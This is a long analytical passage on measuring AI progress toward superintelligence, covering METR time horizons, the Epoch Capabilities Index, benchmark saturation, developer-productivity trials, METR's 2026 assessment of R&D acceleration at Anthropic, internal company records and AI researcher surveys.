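Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and does not measure reliability. On the curve above, the same 16-hour model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about ten minutes. These figures depend on the assumed shape of the curve, and as Marcus notes, there are no published data at such high success rates. How much reliability matters depends on the work. If a computer can easily check the result, four independent attempts at 50% give a 94% chance of at least one success. But attempts by the same model aren't really independent, because it may fail at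 the same point every time.

### The series and where it ran out

In the table, the figure for GPT-2 comes from Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), and the one for Mythos Preview from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of the other figures come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

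| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

METR replaced some tasks in January 2026, so not all the values come from the same version of the test. That revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months in the original study.

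By then the models were close to the limit of the test. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model can complete and harder ones that it usually can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left the upper limit of its estimate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview in May 2026 had an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR said that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

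Marcus argues that the test could still measure much longer horizons if researchers required 80% success. He is right, because a four-hour horizon is well within the range of task lengths. Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noticed that Opus 4.6 was far above the earlier trend at 50% success but close to it at 80%, so part of the apparent jump at 50% was probably noise.

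In November 2026, METR published new measurements that include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier trend, since a 16-hour horizon in March would grow to about 45 hours by September if it doubled every four months.

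The new figure is less directly measured than the old ones because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Measuring those times would be expensive. If three people attempted each of 50 week-long tasks, METR would pay for almost three years of expert work, and month-long tasks would cost four times as much.

### What the tasks leave out

A longer time horizon helps predict the path to superintelligence only if the tasks resemble the work that matters. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. Software scores every original task, which limits the need for judgement. None of the tasks involves working or competing with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for mistakes.

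METR tried to measure this by giving tasks a "messiness" score out of 16. It found similar trends for cleaner and messier tasks, but the average score in its two main task sets was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the finding doesn't cover the kind of work that an AI researcher does.

The November update begins to fill this gap. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it. AI is therefore improving at judgement as well, but METR has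 too few tasks of this kind to calculate a rate. OpenAI's records of work inside the company point to the same gap between clean tests and real tasks.

The scale may also be uneven within software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models passed through most of this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the fast growth in those years may reflect the scale. Above 30 minutes, his curve is close to the straight line that METR assumes, so the scale is less likely to explain the more recent growth.

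### An extrapolation to a working year

A simple extrapolation shows how much these uncertainties matter. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 125 times the 16-hour horizon measured for Mythos Preview, so the horizon would have to double about seven times to reach it (2^7 is 128). The table extrapolates from mid-March 2026, using the 16-hour measurement and both ends of METR's interval.

| Doubling time | Starting from 55 hours | Starting from 16 hours | Starting from 8.5 hours |
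|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | June 2027 | November 2027 | February 2028 |
| 4 months | December 2027 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| 207 days | February 2029 | February 2030 | September 2030 |

The interval alone moves the date by 8 months at the shortest doubling time and by about 18 months at the longest. The choice of doubling time matters more, moving the date by 27 months when the starting point is 16 hours. All three doubling times have some basis in the data. The shortest is METR's estimate for the period since 2024, four months is typical of later estimates, and 207 days is close to the average since 2019.

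Requiring 80% success instead of 50% lowers the starting point to four hours, which adds two doublings. That delays the result by about six months at the fastest rate and 14 months at the slowest. Using the November measurements, the horizon starts at 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, so it would reach a working year in about May 2028, near the middle of the dates in the table.

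These are dates at which AI would complete half of a set of well-specified software projects that each take one person a year. They are not dates for AGI, let alone superintelligence. Nobody has timed people on a large set of such projects, so researchers would need another way to tell whether AI had reached this level.

The extrapolation also assumes a constant doubling time, but *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect a slowdown. From 2024, companies rapidly increased their use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. While reinforcement learning uses a small share of a company's compute, the company can expand it much faster than its total supply of chips. Raising the share from 1% to 50%, for example, is a fiftyfold increase, but after that the share can at most double. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, though it also allowed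 for AI speeding up research enough to shorten the doubling time. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown so far.

### How the Epoch index joins many tests

Most tests are useful for only a few years, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by estimating an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope s for each test, so that they fit all the available scores as closely as possible:

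expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Suppose two tests have difficulties of 130 and 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 on the same scale should score 88% on the easier test and 12% on the harder one. A model with an ability of 150 should score 98% and 50%. The same ten-point gain in ability therefore adds 10 percentage points on the easier test and 38 on the harder one. Epoch AI can work out how far apart the tests are in difficulty by using models that have taken both, much as chess players who never meet can be compared through shared opponents.

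The scores have no natural zero. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80. Small differences between scores mean little because the intervals around them can overlap. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 with an interval of 149.0 to 157.0. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so Gemini 3 Pro's interval covers more than five months of progress.

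Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which matches METR's recent trend. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both measures rely on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which each step represents the same improvement. This problem of units is more basic, and it also affected Bostrom's formula. Suppose successive models score 60%, 80% and 90% on a test. Their order is clear, but the speed of progress depends on the measure. Progress has slowed if we count points gained, which fell from 20 to 10, but it is steady if we count errors, because the error rate halved both times. Lewis also notes that for some goals, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success at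 all would be transformative, so the first 1% may matter more than the other 99%.

Anthropic's internal version of the index, the AECI, is open to the same objection. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but useful ability may not have sped up by the same factor. A path model can avoid part of the problem by predicting specific events, such as the first time an AI completes a certain project, instead of amounts of general ability.

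### Full marks and changing test conditions

Benchmarks can saturate quickly. When FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

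The two scores come from different versions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a correction that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in the top tier. Errors matter most near the top of a scale. If a fifth of the answers in a test's answer key were wrong, a perfect model would score about 80%, and its developers might conclude that it had stopped improving.

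A model's score can depend heavily on the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gave two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the foundation used two different harnesses (the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions). The lower score is from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. The higher one is from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

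The standard harness is better for measuring a trend because the conditions stay the same. The result from the other harness is closer to what the model can achieve with good support, which matters more for predicting when AI will be able to do a job. A forecaster who took an early score from one harness and a later score from the other would count the change of software as progress in the model.

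Writing harder tests delays saturation but can't extend the scale to superintelligence. If a model solves every task in every test, the ECI equation sets no upper limit on its ability, because any higher value of C fits the scores just as well. Time horizons also can't be measured for work that people can't do, because there is no human time to compare against. Setting a baseline for Google DeepMind's definition of ASI would require tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, and no one will employ them to do that.

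Some measures have no maximum score. METR's "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, compares how much people and AI have to spend to get the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. For six AI models, the budget at which human work becomes the better value ranged from $0 to $3,300. This measure can record improvements that no human has made, but it too stops working once AI is the better value at every budget, because there is no longer a crossing point to report.

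After that, researchers could compare AI systems only with one another, as testers of chess programs do. These comparisons can show that a new system beats an old one, but not how far either surpasses people in work with no agreed rules for winning.

### Extending trends or reasoning from difficulty

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that long-range forecasters should rely less on trends. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some degree. But he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks that it can't yet do at all, and these tasks have no useful trend to extend.

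His main evidence is historical. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It omitted question answering, programming, mathematics and image generation, all of which were prominent by 2025. Economists who described AI as a technology for cheap prediction made a similar mistake by assuming that future systems would be better versions of the ones they knew.

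Erdil proposes starting from the human brain, which proves that certain resources are enough for human-level intelligence. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^24 operations by adulthood, the same figure as Cotra's. AI developers can already match this computation and, on most tasks, the amount of data a person learns from, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's.

To estimate when developers might find one, Erdil asks how much total computation the search could take. Developers had already used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations, and he takes 10^45 as an upper limit on the computation evolution used. He treats each tenfold increase between these numbers as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Starting from 10^30, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the 15 steps, which gives a 20% chance of success by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in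 the model, then argues that the true chance should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

This result depends largely on the limits of the range. With an upper limit of 10^35 instead of 10^45, the same calculation would give 60%. Nobody has evidence that each step is equally likely to succeed, and computation used to train commercial models isn't the same as a search for new algorithms. Like Cotra's biological anchors, the method also leaves out the intermediate stages.

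It is more useful for predicting the order in which AI masters different tasks. Erdil expected AI to do well where it has more data than people and where evolution has given people no special advantage. He therefore thought scientific reasoning would be easier to automate than perception and movement, although an influential study had treated scientific skill as protection against automation. The mathematical results of 2026 support him, but mathematics also has answers that a computer can check, so those results don't show that other kinds of science will follow as quickly.

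Extrapolation has also had a mixed record since 2025. METR's original trend implied that AI would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae reported at the time. Based on the November 2026 figures, it would do so in about April 2027. The original trend correctly predicted rapid growth but underestimated its speed, even in software, where AI already had some ability and where Erdil would expect extrapolation to work best.

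Neither method can yet predict when AI will have the judgement that AI research requires. METR's results on evaluation design are verdicts such as "borderline above the bar", which can't be extrapolated as a series of numbers can. Erdil's approach suggests that AI will learn to do such work later than coding, because feedback on it is slow and expensive, but it doesn't predict how much later.

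## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Test scores measure what AI can do by itself on a fixed set of tasks. A path model also needs an estimate of how much faster AI research goes when researchers use AI. The evidence comes from a few experiments and, increasingly, from AI companies' internal records.

### Trials with software developers

In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. According to the abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

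Choosing at random which tasks are done with AI matters because developers normally use AI where they expect it to help. Otherwise, comparing work done with and without AI would partly compare easy tasks with hard ones.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
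| Forecast by experts in economics | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by experts in machine learning | 38% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80. If surveyed, they would have reported working 1.25 times as fast as they did without AI, when their actual speed was 0.84 times as fast.

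Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, such as the size of the projects and their quality standards. They could not entirely rule out that the trial's design caused the slowdown, but the result held across their analyses. Separately, METR (2025) ran an AI agent by itself on a few of the tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review, so a developer who accepted such code would still have had to fix it.

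METR called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and the best models of late 2026 have one of about a working week, so the 19% figure no longer applies to current tools. The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times remains relevant, because companies still rely heavily on their employees' estimates.

The newer data on developers in METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) are hard to interpret because developers had come to depend on AI. Some did not want to join a study that made them do part of their work without it, and those who joined could hold back the tasks they most wanted its help with.

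Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and doesn't affect the rest, saving 25% of the time overall. If developers hold back from the trial half of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving falls to 17%. If they hold back all of them, it falls to zero. This bias grows as AI becomes more useful, which is when a warning would matter most, although METR had described the trial method as promising for early warning of automated AI research.

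### Agents on unpublished research questions

Writing software for an existing project is also a narrow part of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues tested more of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers that were unpublished, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

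Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. The judges also knew their own solutions, which may have made them less open to a different one. Still, the agents could carry out research but were much weaker at producing something an expert would accept, which resembles METR's finding about code that passes tests but fails review.

Agents that only do the engineering could still save an AI company a great deal of time if people choose the questions and check the results. AI companies mostly work this way at present, but neither experiment measures how much time it saves.

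### Coding, research and progress

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were adding eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021–2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines ignores the quality of the code.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much a researcher's total output would rise with eight times as much code. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, then applied several standard economic models. In all of them, output more than doubled. Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. He says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

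A simple formula shows why the gain in research is smaller than the gain in code:

research output = code^a × other work^(1−a)

Here a is the weight of coding in research. If other work stays the same and code grows eightfold, output grows 2.8-fold when a is one half and doubles when a is one third. If half of the new lines add nothing, useful code grows only about fourfold, and output grows 2-fold and 1.6-fold respectively. The gain in output therefore depends on the quality of the code and the weight of coding, and Anthropic's figure measures neither.

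Researchers' output can also mean different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test for a fourfold "serial labor acceleration". Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and having technical staff who got no help from AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic met this test.

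Even a true fourfold gain in research labour would not make AI improve four times as fast. More labour does not add chips for experiments, and part of the progress comes from larger training runs. Suppose half of a company's past progress came from larger runs and half from better methods. If AI doubles the speed of research on methods while training runs keep growing at the same pace, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. For overall progress to double, research on methods would have to be three times as fast.

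A path model needs the progress multiplier, which measures AI's effect on overall progress, because it determines how soon the next stage arrives. A step that would take four years without AI would take four months with a constant multiplier of 12, but more than two years with a constant multiplier of 1.7. A modeller who used the speedup for coding as the progress multiplier would get a far earlier date than the evidence supports.

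Data on coding remain useful as an early signal because companies can collect them every month. The AI Futures Project uses them to predict when AI will take over coding. For later stages, modellers need measurements of progress.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct attempt to measure progress inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

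The assessors interviewed about 15 employees and saw records that no outsider had examined before. Zvi quotes METR's summary of them, which includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
- the history of gains in algorithms and data efficiency;
- training compute and the number of staff;
- the amount of code and the spending on AI agents; and
- internal documents about research that agents had done by themselves.

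Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive to share. Two of its researchers met METR frequently, collected data and commented on the work. METR needed their knowledge to interpret the records, but relying on them meant that the people under assessment helped to explain the evidence.

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

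The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. When METR made different choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for this difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

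Including unreleased models also makes a large difference to the estimate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with the model, gave an acceleration of 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that were not yet public. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October.

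The unreleased models make it harder to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue this. Public data may therefore reveal an acceleration only months after it has started, which is a practical problem for path models.

METR based its overall conclusion on more than the index. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment believe that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and members of the team disagreed.

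METR regards even a doubling as surprising because research tends to get harder and progress depends partly on growth in compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require a large increase in something else. METR's staff do not appear to have sought this result. Zvi writes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

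The conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks". The AECI consists mainly of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to messier work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. However, METR saw signs that the index had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effect, and that some growth rates had recently increased again.

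### How much of the acceleration came from AI

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI traced it to reasoning models, which are trained with a new method to work through a problem in steps before they answer.

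METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but had substantial uncertainty about this figure. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The 80% refers to the increase in speed, and a path model needs the multiplier. If progress is a times as fast as before and AI accounts for a share s of the increase, then:

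progress multiplier = a / (1 + (1 − s)(a − 1))

If a is 2 and s is 80%, progress without AI would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so the multiplier is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues used this value when they moved their forecasts in November. The table gives the result for METR's central figure and both ends of its range.

| Overall acceleration | AI causes 50% of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
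|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |

METR's conclusions are therefore compatible with a multiplier anywhere from 1.2 to 2.1, even if the 80% is exactly right. The formula also assumes that AI gave no help before October 2025. AI did give some help before then, so the multiplier compared with a world without AI help should be somewhat higher.

The main difficulty is accounting for inputs other than training compute. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have analysed how the inputs to AI development have risen. A company that hires more researchers, buys more data and runs more experiments should make faster progress even if its AI has not become more helpful. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, for example, a company that grew from 1,000 to 1,500 researchers would improve its models 1.5 times as fast without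 any help from AI. METR had figures for staff and several kinds of compute, but readers can't repeat the calculation, so the 80% figure remains a judgement.

Combining several companies' revenue can also show growth accelerating when no single company's growth has sped up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times. Even at those constant rates, the total would grow faster as Anthropic's share increased.

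### Why the staff polls count for little

Anthropic employees report much larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double the figure staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. An engineer who finishes a program in an hour instead of a day may then wait for chips, a colleague's decision or the end of a training run. When work takes less time, people also take on tasks they would not previously have thought worth doing, so twelve times as much output may be worth far less than twelve times as much of the old work.

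In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that used a staff survey to support its conclusion about risk. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers of this kind. It therefore gave the survey little weight as reassurance, just as it later gave the Slack polls little weight as evidence of acceleration.

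In interviews, employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". People who use AI heavily but still direct the research seem to have achieved a twofold acceleration. This suggests that much of the acceleration can come before the stage at which AI takes over any whole area of the work.

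### Bottlenecks and redactions

A forecast also depends on whether anything will limit this feedback. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is relevant to the dispute over whether AI researchers would run short of chips for their experiments, which estimates from public data had not settled.

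METR says, however, that it is not confident in its current assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Twelve months is also short compared with the whole path from early AI to superintelligence. A shortage that had no effect on a company with human researchers and AI assistants could still matter once millions of AI researchers competed for the same chips.

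Outsiders can't examine the reasoning, because in the public version of METR's report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the full report, which was about 100 pages long. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material, which includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Equations and simulations of AI progress lack similar quantities.

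ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a defence of the redactions by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR.

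That is a serious argument for hiding methods, but a weaker one for hiding totals. A competitor would learn much less from a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, or from the share of compute that goes to experiments, than from a description of the techniques behind them, and modellers could use these totals to test their assumptions. Some totals may still reveal more than they seem to, and METR notes that it could not describe certain redactions clearly without giving away protected information.

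Seeing the evidence might not settle the question either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. The public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

Readers have some reason to be cautious about that judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed all of this itself, which makes deliberate bias less likely, but disclosure can't replace a review of the same data by a second team.

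### Anthropic's own figures

Before METR published, Anthropic had described its acceleration more cautiously in public. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate.

A private version of the same report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

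The difference between "not yet two" and 1.97 is tiny, but it matters because a round number can become a threshold, and readers of the public version could have supposed that Anthropic was well below it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

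In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Zvi gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5. This conflicts with METR's estimate less than it seems to, because 1.5 is the lower end of METR's interval, METR's data included newer models, and a company can be moving twice as fast at one point without having sustained that pace.

Anthropic also introduced an R&D Automation Index that month, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so errors in how Claude judges its own role would directly affect the index.

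The share of work Claude does doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. The index is therefore compatible with METR's estimate but doesn't confirm it.

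The date predicted from the index depends on the curve chosen. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that this research may be almost fully automated by the end of that year. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% in about February 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve through 1% and 26%, it reaches 92% in February 2027. Two data points can't show which curve is right, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

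McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a further report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so investors, regulators and forecasters all had reason to want figures that outsiders could check.

### Records of everyday work at OpenAI and Google

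OpenAI and Google have records of how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths in their employees' daily use. These records avoid some weaknesses of benchmarks, because employees ask for things they need, often explain them badly, and decide whether the result is good enough.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that in tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes had needed a person to intervene. If 60% of such tasks had succeeded, fewer than 30% would have succeeded without help. A time horizon can therefore change considerably depending on whether assisted successes are counted.

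Naam derives 80% time horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes from company records of this kind. The estimates from benchmarks would be about nine and six hours, some 33 and 41 times longer. If everyday work is the right guide, an AI that seems able to do a day's work reliably can be relied on only for tasks that take minutes.

Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured. An employee who knows a program well can fix a fault in 16 minutes when an equally skilled newcomer would need over an hour. METR designs its tasks for people who lack that background knowledge, so the same work can count as longer on its scale. If newcomers took five times as long, a 16-minute horizon would become 80 minutes, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to about 7.

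Some failures in everyday use also have little to do with the AI's ability. A request may leave out something essential, or the employee may change the goal halfway through. Benchmark designers remove such problems, which makes their results cleaner but less representative of everyday use. A path model has to include them, because most research work starts with an unclear goal. But a company can reduce them with better instructions and tools, even without a better AI model.

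Even if Naam's figures are right, their effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap stays the same. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months it delays any given horizon by about 20 months and leaves the pace unchanged. A widening gap would delay later horizons by much more, so the slow growth in OpenAI's records is the more important part of Naam's case.

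Slow growth in such records could hide faster improvement in the models, because people tend to ask more of a tool as it gets better. If employees first give AI only the simplest one-hour tasks and later add difficult ones, the success rate for one-hour tasks could stay flat while the AI improves a great deal. Employees could also learn to avoid the tasks at which AI fails, which would make progress look faster than it is. To find out which effect is larger, OpenAI and Google would have to give the same sample of real requests to each new model and have employees judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

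## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Company records describe work that AI already does. Many published dates for later stages come from expert judgement, so a modeller needs to know what path experts expect and how well they have predicted AI in the past.

### What AI researchers predict

AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, which 2,778 people answered, and compares it with the earlier ones. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

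Some respondents get a question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others get a question about "full automation of labour", which requires machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows when the combined forecast for each milestone reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
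|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts calculated these years from survey answers in which each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. It fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so none of the years is the typical respondent's own answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

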